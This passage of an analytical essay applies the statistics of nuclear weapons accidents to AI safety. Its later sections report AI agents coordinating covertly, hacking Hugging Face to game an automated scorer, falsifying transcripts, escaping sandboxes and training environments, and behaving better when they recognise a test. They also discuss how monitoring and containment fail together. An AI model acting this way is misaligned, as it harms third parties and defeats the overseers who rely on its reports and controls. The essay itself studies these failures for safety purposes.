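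The mistaken flight from Minot added very little exposure compared with years of airborne alert, so it doesn't reverse the improvement since 1968. But it put nuclear weapons back on a flying bomber without anyone deciding to do so. Low exposure explains most of why accidents have been rare since 1968, and it depends on procedures. At Minot those procedures failed in a way that better switches inside the warheads could not have prevented.

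## What a record of zero detonations shows statistically

No accident is known to have caused a nuclear yield, but the chance of one could still have been above zero. Someone who rolls a die six times has a one-in-three chance of never rolling a six, even though any roll could have produced one. Similarly, a record of accidents without a nuclear yield is strong evidence against a high chance of a yield per accident, but weak evidence against a low one.

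### The rule of three

Suppose *n* accidents have happened, each with the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear yield, and none of them affected another. Each accident had a 1 − *p* chance of ending without a yield, so the chance that all of them did is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would give a clean record only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

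*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples, quoted in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), include a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a death.

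Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. The rule is too pessimistic for very small samples. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggested dividing 3 by *n* + 1.7 rather than by *n*, which comes within about 1% of the exact answer for three or more trials.

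The table applies the exact formula to several ways of counting the nuclear record.

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a nuclear yield | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A detonation of high explosive around a core at Palomares or Thule, if all four Thule bombs detonated | 6 | 39% per detonation |
| An official accident with a presumably complete weapon | 15 | 18% per accident |
| Any accident on the official list | 32 | 9% per accident |
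| A year since 1945 | 80 | 3.7% per year |
| A weapon in Sandia's count of accidents and incidents | 1,200 | 0.25% per weapon |

The 39% means that if each detonation had a 39% chance of causing a nuclear yield, six in a row would produce no yield only one time in twenty. Like the other figures, it is not an estimate of the risk. The true chance could be 1% or one in a billion, or even above 39% if the clean record was unusually lucky.

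The table also cannot establish how likely a weapon is to detonate in a fire. In *Command and Control*, Schlosser reported that 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire by 1968 without detonating. For those 23, the upper bound is 12% per weapon, so the record would not be very surprising even if each burning bomb had a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear yield.

### Counting smaller units

Dividing the record into smaller pieces gives more trials and a lower bound for each one, but it doesn't lower the bound for the whole arsenal. Suppose the world had kept 10,000 weapons for 80 years without an accidental detonation. With 800,000 weapon-years, the rule of three would put the risk below about four in a million per weapon per year. That sounds more reassuring than 3.7% a year, but across 10,000 weapons it comes to about 4% a year, which is the same bound apart from rounding.

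Dividing the record into more trials adds no evidence. When the chance *p* of a detonation in each trial is small, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the expected number of detonations. If that number is three, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. So however we count the trials, a clean record is evidence that the expected number of accidental detonations since 1945 was below about three.

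A record of zero accidental detonations in 80 years is consistent with nuclear weapons and handling practices dangerous enough to cause an average of one in that time. At that level of danger, there would still have been a 37% chance of none.

### Three million accidents

The American standard since 1968 allows a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation each time a weapon is in an accident. To support that figure at 95% confidence from the record alone, we would need about three million weapons to go through accidents without a nuclear yield. Sandia counted 1,200 weapons over about 18 years. At that rate, reaching three million would take roughly 45,000 years. Most of the events Sandia counted were also too mild to test the standard.

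The upper bound on the risk of detonation from the 32 official accidents is about 90,000 times the permitted risk. Counting the 1,200 weapons instead lowers it to 2,500 times, but only by treating a warhead that fell off a truck as equivalent to one in a burning bomber.

Engineers have the same problem with other machines that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered computers that control aircraft, nuclear reactors or the arming of nuclear warheads. They supposed that such a system must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

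Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about its reliability should give it a 50% chance of running at least as long again before it fails. Such an observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failing to give it even odds of running for another billion.

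Applied to the nuclear record, their result would give a 50% chance of another 80 years without an accidental detonation. That is a poor forecast because it ignores that aircraft now carry far fewer weapons and that engineers know a great deal about how the weapons work. But it does show that 80 years without a detonation is weak evidence by itself, and that any greater confidence has to come from this other knowledge.

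### How much the record should change a person's mind

In the early 1960s, people already disagreed about the record of zero detonations. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, described some readers as satisfied, almost to the point of complacency, with the military's "fail safe" techniques. Others pointed to 50 known weapon failures, none of which had caused a nuclear detonation. Fifty failures without a detonation give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on the chance that a failure causes one, which is consistent with both views.

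Bayesian statistics can help explain why the disagreement lasted. In this approach, people start with a belief about the risk, called a prior, and adjust it according to how likely the actual outcome would be at each possible level of risk.

Suppose one engineer believes that an accident has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield, and another believes the chance is one in 100. The first would have expected 32 clean accidents with near certainty. For the second, the chance of 32 clean accidents was 0.99^32, or about 72%. The ratio between these chances, called the likelihood ratio, is

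0.99997 / 0.725 ≈ 1.4.

Someone who originally thought the two engineers equally likely to be right should now give the optimist a 58% chance. Counting only the 15 accidents that involved complete weapons lowers the ratio to 1.16 and the optimist's chance to 54%. The record would need about 300 accidents without a detonation to favour the optimist by 20 to 1.

Statisticians usually spread the prior over a range of probabilities, because most people don't believe in a single exact value. One convenient way is to treat the prior as a record of imaginary accidents. If that record has *a* detonations in *m* accidents, the average estimate starts at *a*/*m* and falls to *a*/(*m* + *n*) after *n* real accidents without a detonation. The table shows how 32 real accidents without a detonation change three priors, each based on one imaginary detonation.

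| Prior | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| One detonation in 2 accidents | 50% | 2.9% |
| One detonation in 100 accidents | 1% | 0.76% |
| One detonation in a million accidents | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

The record has a large effect only on the prior in the top row, which treats every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians often use this prior as a neutral starting point, but it implies a 50% chance that the probability of a nuclear explosion in an accident is above 50%. Hardly anyone who understood the weapons would have believed that, and Winkler and colleagues object to such priors for this reason. They also point out that supposedly neutral priors give different results when no events have happened. Another common one, equivalent to half a detonation in one accident, would give 1.5% here instead of 2.9%.

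Winkler and colleagues' main example is a dye used in medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, only because so few people had taken it. Winkler's team instead used a prior centred on the old dye's risk and got an average estimate of 0.022%, which they thought was a better basis for a decision than the upper bound.

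A similar mistake is possible with nuclear weapons. No publicly known crash or fuel fire has tested a complete weapon with strong links, so the upper bound for modern weapons from accidents alone is 100%, compared with 18% for the older weapons in the 15 accidents. Someone who ranked weapons by these bounds would choose the old bombs, although Sandia's fire tests give good reason to prefer the new ones. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns more generally that decision makers who use the rule of three to compare options may mix incompatible methods.

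A pessimistic bound can also make a risk look smaller. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 5.3% using their best estimate of the test's false positive rate, but only 1.8% using the upper bound for that rate.

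### Accidents are not rolls of a die

The formula assumes that every trial carries the same risk, that the trials are independent and that the thing being tested stays the same, none of which is true of nuclear accidents.

In 16 of the 32 official accidents, the core was missing or outside the weapon, so a nuclear yield was impossible. These accidents are evidence for keeping cores apart from bombs, but they can't lower the bound for a weapon with its core inside. Excluding them and the one unclear case doubles the bound from 9% to 18%.

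The remaining 15 accidents also varied greatly in risk, and the bound applies only to their average. Suppose 14 of them each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield, and the other had a 50% chance. There would still be about a 50% chance that none of the 15 produced a yield. We can't tell from 15 accidents without a yield whether Goldsboro was that dangerous.

Weapons in the same crash don't provide independent trials. The six explosive detonations in the table came from two crashes, and the bombs in each crash had similar designs and hit similar ground at about the same time. If all the bombs in a crash had to behave alike, there would be only two trials, and the upper bound would rise from 39% to 78%. The right figure is between these two, because bombs that hit the ground separately can detonate at different points.

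Changes in risk over time make the annual figure harder to interpret. Hellman used a constant yearly risk in a study of nuclear war, while acknowledging that the real risk had varied greatly. The risk of an accidental detonation probably varied at least as much. If almost all of it fell in the ten years from 1958 to 1968, when bombers carried early sealed-pit weapons on airborne alert, only those ten years are relevant. The upper bound for each of them is then 26%, and the 70 or so years outside that decade do not reduce it.

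Weapon designs also changed. In an October 1958 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors. The United States' clean record at that point was almost worthless as an argument against these proposals, because it came almost entirely from capsule weapons, while the services were introducing sealed-pit ones. The official list contains no accident before November 1958 in which the core was clearly inside the weapon, and only one in which it may have been. If that accident is counted, the upper bound on the probability of detonation per accident is 95%; otherwise it is 100%.

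Littlewood and Strigini point out that when we judge a new product by the success of older ones, our sample of old products may be too small, and the new product may differ from them in some way that matters. They found no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. Nuclear weapons are easier to compare, since engineers can see whether two bombs use the same switch or the same arrangement of explosive, but no formula converts that similarity into a number of trials.

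Even a repair makes the earlier record less useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, possibly worse, and that confidence in the repaired system has to be built up again. The modified Mark 39 bombs, for example, had an improved switch but no longer had the safing pins, so the years of experience with the pins provided little evidence about the modified bombs.

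### Why tests can justify more confidence

Engineers can't observe three million accidents, but they may be able to run thousands of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a switch wrongly closes less than once in 1,000 crashes, they need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. Two different switches would need about 6,000 tests in total. If the switches fail independently, multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one in a million on the chance that both wrongly close in the same crash.

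Multiplying the two upper limits is more cautious than using a single 95% bound, because it's less likely that both switches are as bad as their limits than that one is. But the calculation assumes that the switches fail independently, which can make the answer far too optimistic, and a clean record is a poor way to check that assumption.

Butler and Finelli show why with two versions of a computer program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A century of testing would still probably produce no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

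Shared weaknesses are common in software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli thought independence was a more reasonable assumption for physical failures in hardware, if the parts had separate power supplies and enough shielding. Weaver lists independence as a principle of modern weapon safety, alongside isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, but adds that it gets harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

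A test can also be more informative than an accident because engineers can measure how close a part came to failing. Suppose weak links fail at 200°C on average, with individual links varying by about 10°C, and the strong link they protect stays safe up to 500°C. A few dozen measurements would reveal a gap of about thirty times the normal variation. If the engineers recorded only whether each weapon exploded, a few dozen clean results would leave an upper bound of several per cent on the probability of an explosion. The hydronuclear experiments of 1960 had the same advantage because they measured how close a core came to a runaway chain reaction without letting one happen.

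This works when more stress brings a part steadily closer to failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can build a physical structure stronger than it needs to be and rely on it under lighter loads. Software usually has no such margin, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of inputs that nobody has noticed rather than from excessive load.

Tests can cover only conditions that engineers have thought of and can reproduce, and Weaver points out that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe. Stevens, who helped prove them wrong, concluded in a passage published by the National Security Archive in 2022 that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Testing can still reduce the unknown part of the risk much more than decades without a detonation can.

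### Estimating the risk from near misses

Another way to learn about an event that has never happened is to study the steps that lead to it, because some of those have happened. For a bomb like the ones at Goldsboro, the chance of a nuclear yield when an aircraft breaks up is roughly

(chance that the break-up defeats the other barriers) × (chance that the arm/safe switch is then closed).

The second chance has to be the one that applies during a break-up. The switch's failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

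The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979. When equipment fails at a reactor, analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the core. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. This lets them learn from many small failures without waiting for a disaster.

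In Bomb 1 at Goldsboro, the pins, generator, timer and pressure switch were no longer barriers, so we can set the first chance at about one. Nobody knows the second, although the National Security Archive called the arming switch "highly vulnerable".

The results depend heavily on what we assume about the switch. Suppose ten bombs of this type fell in separate break-ups:

| Chance that the switch closes in a break-up | Chance of at least one nuclear yield in ten falls |
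|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% |

Even under the worst of these assumptions, there would be a 35% chance of no nuclear yield in ten falls, so a clean record couldn't rule out that assumption. But the calculation does show which number matters, and tests could improve the estimate of it, for example by damaging aircraft wiring in a laboratory and measuring how often 28 volts reach the arming line. If the switch closes in one break-up in 100, Goldsboro was 10,000 times more serious than the least serious event that the reactor programme would count as a precursor.

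Reactor analysts have more data on how often each part fails than people who study nuclear weapons, because reactors run continuously and their safety equipment is tested regularly. Reactor operators also have to report problems. For nuclear weapons, Bennett lists 13 close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation, far fewer than the number of known accidents and incidents, and many events may never have been listed.

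A fire in a Minuteman III missile silo in Wyoming went unnoticed for five days in 2008. According to Weaver, workers discovered it only when they came to check a faulty sensor and found that heat had destroyed cables leading to the missile. The warhead and most of the missile were undamaged.

Unreported events bias the two methods in opposite directions. An accident without a nuclear yield counts as one more trial without a detonation, so leaving it out makes the upper bound too high. If analysts don't hear about fires and faulty switches, they will underestimate how often the early steps towards a detonation happen, which makes their estimate from near misses too low.

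Estimates of this kind can be much higher than a clean record might suggest. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* uses Bayesian reasoning to study three ways a nuclear war could have started, including accidents and false alarms. It puts the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, even though none had happened. This is consistent with the record, because a 50% chance over 66 years is only about 1% a year, and 66 years without a nuclear war give an upper bound of 4.4% a year. The estimate depends on how likely Lundgren thought each crisis or false alarm was to escalate, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

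### When a near miss is bad news

A near miss contains both a failure and a success, and an example can show how to weigh them. Suppose that, before Goldsboro, an engineer is estimating the risk that an aircraft break-up causes a nuclear yield. She thinks there is a 90% chance that break-ups defeat the pins, timer and pressure switch only one time in 100, and a 10% chance that they always do. She also thinks it equally likely that the arm/safe switch would close in one break-up in ten or in one in 1,000. Averaging over these possibilities, she estimates an 11% chance of losing the other barriers and a 5% chance that the switch closes. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.55%.

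Then a bomber breaks up, and one of its bombs loses every barrier except the switch. This would have been very surprising if break-ups rarely defeated the other barriers, so she becomes 92% confident that they always do. Because the switch held, she lowers her estimate of the chance that it fails from 5.05% to 4.8%. But her overall estimate of the chance of a detonation rises to 4.4%, eight times what it was.

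If she had known from the start that a break-up always defeats the other barriers, she would have learned from the accident only that the switch held once, and her overall estimate would have fallen from 5.05% to 4.8%.

A near miss should raise the estimated risk of an accidental nuclear detonation if it shows that barriers are weaker, or dangerous conditions more common, than people had thought. The four armed Mark 28 bombs were a reason to raise it. A near miss should lower the estimate, usually only a little, if everyone had expected the hazard and the last barrier worked. Palomares is closer to this second kind, at least for the risk of a nuclear yield, because Los Alamos had already prepared for an impact that set off the high explosive.

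Organisations often become more confident after a near miss without asking which kind it was. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Those shuttles had landed safely, and NASA's managers came to accept the damage. But the design did not allow for any erosion, so each damaged seal was evidence that the engineers did not understand the joint it sealed.

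The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is "little comfort for the next". Weaver quotes him when discussing nuclear accidents. Feynman allowed an exception for a danger that is "completely understood". Engineers had studied one-point safety experimentally, and they understood it better than how the wiring of a bomber would behave as the plane broke apart.

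In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments on how people judge near misses. Participants rated the manager of a fictional space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure through luck. The manager's decisions were the same each time, but participants rated the lucky manager much more highly than the one whose mission had failed, and nearly as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even when they estimated the same chance of damage as everyone else.

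Military officials made similar judgements about nuclear weapons. Weaver quotes a statement printed in the New York Times two months after the Palomares accident, that the chances of an accidental nuclear explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". The accident had given some evidence that bombs of that type were one-point safe, but it could not support such a strong claim about every weapon and every kind of accident.

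### Would anyone be left to count?

Only survivors can study the record, so it may be subject to survivorship bias. If every accidental detonation killed everyone who could have recorded it, any surviving observers would find a record of zero detonations no matter how dangerous the weapons were, and they could infer nothing about the risk from it.

Survivorship bias is only a small problem for accidental detonations. If Bomb 1 had exploded at Goldsboro, it would have killed a great many people in North Carolina, but the rest of the world would have known about it, and the historical record would now include one detonation. The record of zero is therefore real evidence, even if it is weak.

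The exception is an accidental detonation that started a nuclear war, which military analysts in the 1950s considered possible because the explosion might have looked like an attack. Suppose one accidental detonation in ten would have led to a war that left nobody to keep records. We could then observe only nine-tenths of the risk, and the upper bound would rise from 3.7% to 4.1% a year. If half of all accidental detonations had ended that way, the bound would be about 7%. Both assumptions are probably too pessimistic, since many accidents happened outside a crisis and even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Survivorship bias is a more serious concern for estimates of the risk of nuclear war itself, such as Lundgren's, because a war is much more likely than a single accident to kill everyone who could have recorded it.

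## What arguments for optimism about AI control can take from this record

The strongest argument optimists can draw from the nuclear record is roughly that if flawed organisations could prevent an accidental nuclear detonation for eight decades, flawed organisations can keep AI under control too. The organisations that kept nuclear weapons were secretive and often careless, and they learned how the weapons behaved in accidents only after thousands were in service. Even so, no known accident has caused a nuclear yield. Engineers gave the weapons several layers of protection, studied what went wrong and improved the designs. AI developers also use layers of protection and study their failures.

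The argument for optimism doesn't require perfect safeguards, so a list of nuclear weapons accidents can't refute it. An optimist can accept that every reported safeguard failure at Goldsboro happened and still argue that the system had enough protection left to prevent a detonation.

OpenAI makes a related but more careful argument. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes "defense in depth", in which other layers of protection help if one fails. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) takes aviation and nuclear power as models of rigorous safety argument, while acknowledging how hard it is to be as rigorous about AI. OpenAI is borrowing those industries' methods, which is easier to defend than relying on their accident records. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report,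 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman think that even an AI system that behaves as people intend could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand.

An optimist could conclude from the nuclear record that an accident is unlikely to become a catastrophe, that institutions learn from near misses, and that AI safeguards are reliable. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

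### Why a low risk per accident does not carry over

The 15 official accidents with presumably complete weapons put an upper bound of 18% on the average chance of a nuclear yield per accident. This is a weak limit even for bombs, and it depends on how bombs respond to crashes and fires. An implosion weapon has to work almost perfectly to produce its full yield, so damage usually makes it less able to explode as designed. An AI system that escapes a test environment keeps all its abilities. Unlike a stray current, it can also keep trying different ways around a barrier.

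The best-documented AI near miss shows this difference. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

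OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

| What the investigators counted | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
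| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | tens of thousands launched |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | the 1,200 on the board |
| Agents that joined once the attack had gathered pace | over 90% | 533 active on the board at that stage |
| Transcripts that agents had falsified in places | about 7% | the transcripts evaluated |

These figures come from one hacking test with faulty tasks and a leak between supposedly separate environments, so they don't measure the chance that an AI agent will attack a company in ordinary use. The 700 attackers also weren't independent trials, because they worked together on a board that a single agent had started. Without that agent, the number could have been far lower. The bombs at Palomares and Thule weren't independent trials either, because those at each site were aboard the same plane.

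It is also hard to say which barrier stopped the incident from becoming worse. Investigators at Goldsboro could point to a switch, but the attack at Hugging Face died down after many of the agents' runs had ended and the search had produced nothing useful about the scorer. The limited damage was partly luck, because the agents' aim happened to be narrow and no safeguard had ensured that.

Other AI incidents are known in less detail. According to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, Anthropic, a rival developer, revealed that its model Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. The significance of three breaches depends on whether they occurred in ten tests or ten million. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users'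 intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Like Sandia's count of 1,200 weapons, this total combines events of different severity, and calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often agents ran without trouble.

The incidents are more useful as evidence about particular barriers. The July incident should greatly raise estimates of how likely hundreds of isolated agents are to find one another and cooperate, which someone could reasonably have thought unlikely beforehand. Goldsboro should have made an engineer more worried about aircraft break-ups for the same reason.

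### Institutions do learn, but often late

The nuclear record best supports the conclusion that institutions learn from near misses. After Goldsboro, the Air Force took the unmodified Mark 39 bombs off duty, and Los Alamos and Sandia found and corrected other weaknesses before any caused a nuclear yield.

In the same history, the organisations with authority over the weapons took a long time to act on what engineers had learned. The Mark 39 modification had had official approval for a year when the bomber broke up. Glenn Fowler wrote to the government in 1974 asking it to restrict quick-reaction alert, but the missiles from the Grand Forks bomber stayed on alert until 1990.

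OpenAI reacted faster after the Hugging Face attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by rewarding successful behaviour, of its latest models intended for release. The company isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. It estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. The company also had a reason to act besides the attack, because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking capabilities.

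These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Similarly, current apparently bypassed the new switch in a modified Mark 39 near Yuba City. In both cases the organisation had fixed a known weakness, and an accident then exposed another.

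Learning also has to keep up with the technology. The government's 16-year delay over alert missiles was dangerous, but the weapons were still the ones Fowler's engineers had worried about at the start. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* points out that less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a candidate to replace it. An AI developer that took even one year to act on a warning could be fixing a model it no longer used, while the newer models had other weaknesses.

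### Pauses and the end of airborne alert

Ending airborne alert kept bombs out of crashes because the change was permanent. If the Air Force had grounded the bombers for two weeks after Thule and then sent the same number up again, the pause would have prevented very few crashes.

OpenAI's pauses were temporary. They were useful because they gave engineers time to improve the safeguards, but most of the reduction in risk has to come from the changes made before training resumed. A company may also delay training for reasons other than an accident. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident.

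A closer parallel to the end of airborne alert is OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Training restarted on that basis on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This removes a source of exposure however well a particular model behaves. OpenAI also built a substitute, an offline collection of stored web material for agents to use, much as the armed forces could rely on missiles when they grounded the alert bombers.

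The parallel is incomplete. The bombers stopped flying with nuclear weapons, but OpenAI intends to restore wider access once its safeguards justify it, and hasn't specified what would be good enough. Agents also still do the risky part of their work after training, when they can reach the internet. IT之家 reported that OpenAI's employees can give models access to the wider internet, company messages and internal code. Customers use agents to browse websites and operate apps.

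### What it takes to borrow a track record

The nuclear record contains no direct evidence that AI safeguards are reliable, because nobody has used an arm/safe switch to contain a language model. An optimist would need to show that AI's situation resembles the one in which nuclear safeguards held. The same question arises when a developer uses an old model's good behaviour as evidence about a new one. In either case, a track record is a good guide only to the extent that:

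1. people can count the exposures and tell the severe ones from the mild ones;
2. the system stays much the same, or engineers understand how changes affect its safety;
3. past events tested the safeguards that will matter in future;
4. those safeguards fail independently, or engineers know what could defeat them together;
5. organisations report failures even when nobody was hurt.

Nuclear weapons met these conditions unevenly. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, does badly on stability and independence, but it could do better than nuclear weapons on testing and reporting.

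People send language models billions of queries a day, so if every use counts as an exposure, a few months without a disaster produce an enormous number of uneventful trials. Most of them test safeguards about as little as leaving a bomb in its crate. A request for a recipe tests almost nothing about an agent that can run code for several days. A useful count would cover long runs with powerful tools, and separate those in which a model met an obstacle it had some reason to get around. Developers may now be able to produce such a count, since OpenAI monitors its advanced reinforcement learning runs and its evaluations.

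Stability is the hardest condition for AI to meet, because a new model can have abilities the old one lacked and can also behave worse. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new model was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. A clean record for the earlier model would have made users too confident about its successor.

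The nuclear arsenal went through a similar change when sealed-pit weapons replaced capsule weapons, whose clean record had depended largely on the separate core. A model's inability to do serious harm is the AI equivalent of that separate core. If early models caused no catastrophe because they weren't capable of it, their record is very little evidence that more capable models will be safe.

Tests may also misrepresent how a model behaves in use. A switch that stays open in a laboratory furnace should also stay open at the same temperature in a burning aircraft, provided the other conditions match. A language model may behave differently when its input shows signs of a test. OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model recognises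 most tests and behaves better in them, 10,000 good results could be weaker evidence of how it behaves in use than a few hundred from tests it couldn't tell apart from real work.

AI has a real advantage in that developers can test its safeguards directly. OpenAI has its own models attack the systems that contain them, much as Stan Spray's group burned circuit boards at Sandia. Engadget reported that these agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them and found a hidden way to communicate, and that OpenAI then fixed the flaws and added checks. The escapes also confirm that the barriers still had weaknesses after the company had strengthened them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says more generally that, with current systems, AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

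The tests still have to cover the activities where failures occur. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had been "especially focused" on internal use of advanced models and on training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work, but the Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation.

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. The 1,200 agents ran in separate environments but could find one another through a shared internal service. That service was a common weakness, like the junction box that the four Mark 28 bombs shared. OpenAI has since removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable.

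Greater capability can weaken several layers at once. InfoCom reported OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and a more capable model is also likely to be better at finding gaps in its containment. Suppose a model escapes in one run in 1,000 and the monitoring misses one escape in 100. Both safeguards then fail in one run in 100,000. If the next model is ten times as likely to escape and ten times as likely to evade monitoring when it does, both fail in one run in 1,000, which is a hundred times as often.

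AI developers have so far done better at reporting incidents than the armed forces did in the 1950s and 1960s. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, on the same day as the independent investigation. The Defense Department didn't prepare its list of 32 accidents until the end of 1980, and Sandia's engineers didn't see the military's longer list until even later.

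The outside investigators at OpenAI had more access than a journalist would get. They spent six days on the company's premises and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where they said otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

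AI also creates a reporting problem that nuclear investigators didn't have. At Goldsboro, engineers could read the switch positions from the wreckage. The agents in the July incident had worked on ways to falsify their transcripts, apparently to mislead the automated scorer, and sometimes succeeded. The falsifications investigators saw were small, but a developer can't rely on an incident log that the system under investigation can change. OpenAI now recommends storing the records so that nobody can alter them.

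### Forecasting failures before they happen

Developers want to know how often a model will fail among billions of uses, but they can test only a tiny fraction of that number before release. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers at 0.3%. At a billion questions a day, that would allow up to three million dangerous answers.

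*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each question by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that usually refuses a question may occasionally answer it. The researchers measured how elicitation probability rose towards the most dangerous questions in the test and projected the trend to a larger number of questions.

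The trend follows a power law. If *p*(*n*) is the elicitation probability of roughly the most dangerous question in *n*, then

−log *p*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*c*),

where the researchers choose *C* and *c* to fit the ten most dangerous questions in the test. For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, or 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-100 chance, or 10^−2. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst question in 10,000 will have a one-in-ten chance, and the worst in 100,000 will have about a 32% chance. The developer can see the danger coming even though 1,000 test questions may have produced no harmful answer.

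The team used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider set of forecasts about the worst question, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The team also gave a model thousands of different instructions and forecast how likely it would be to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has a real task and tools.

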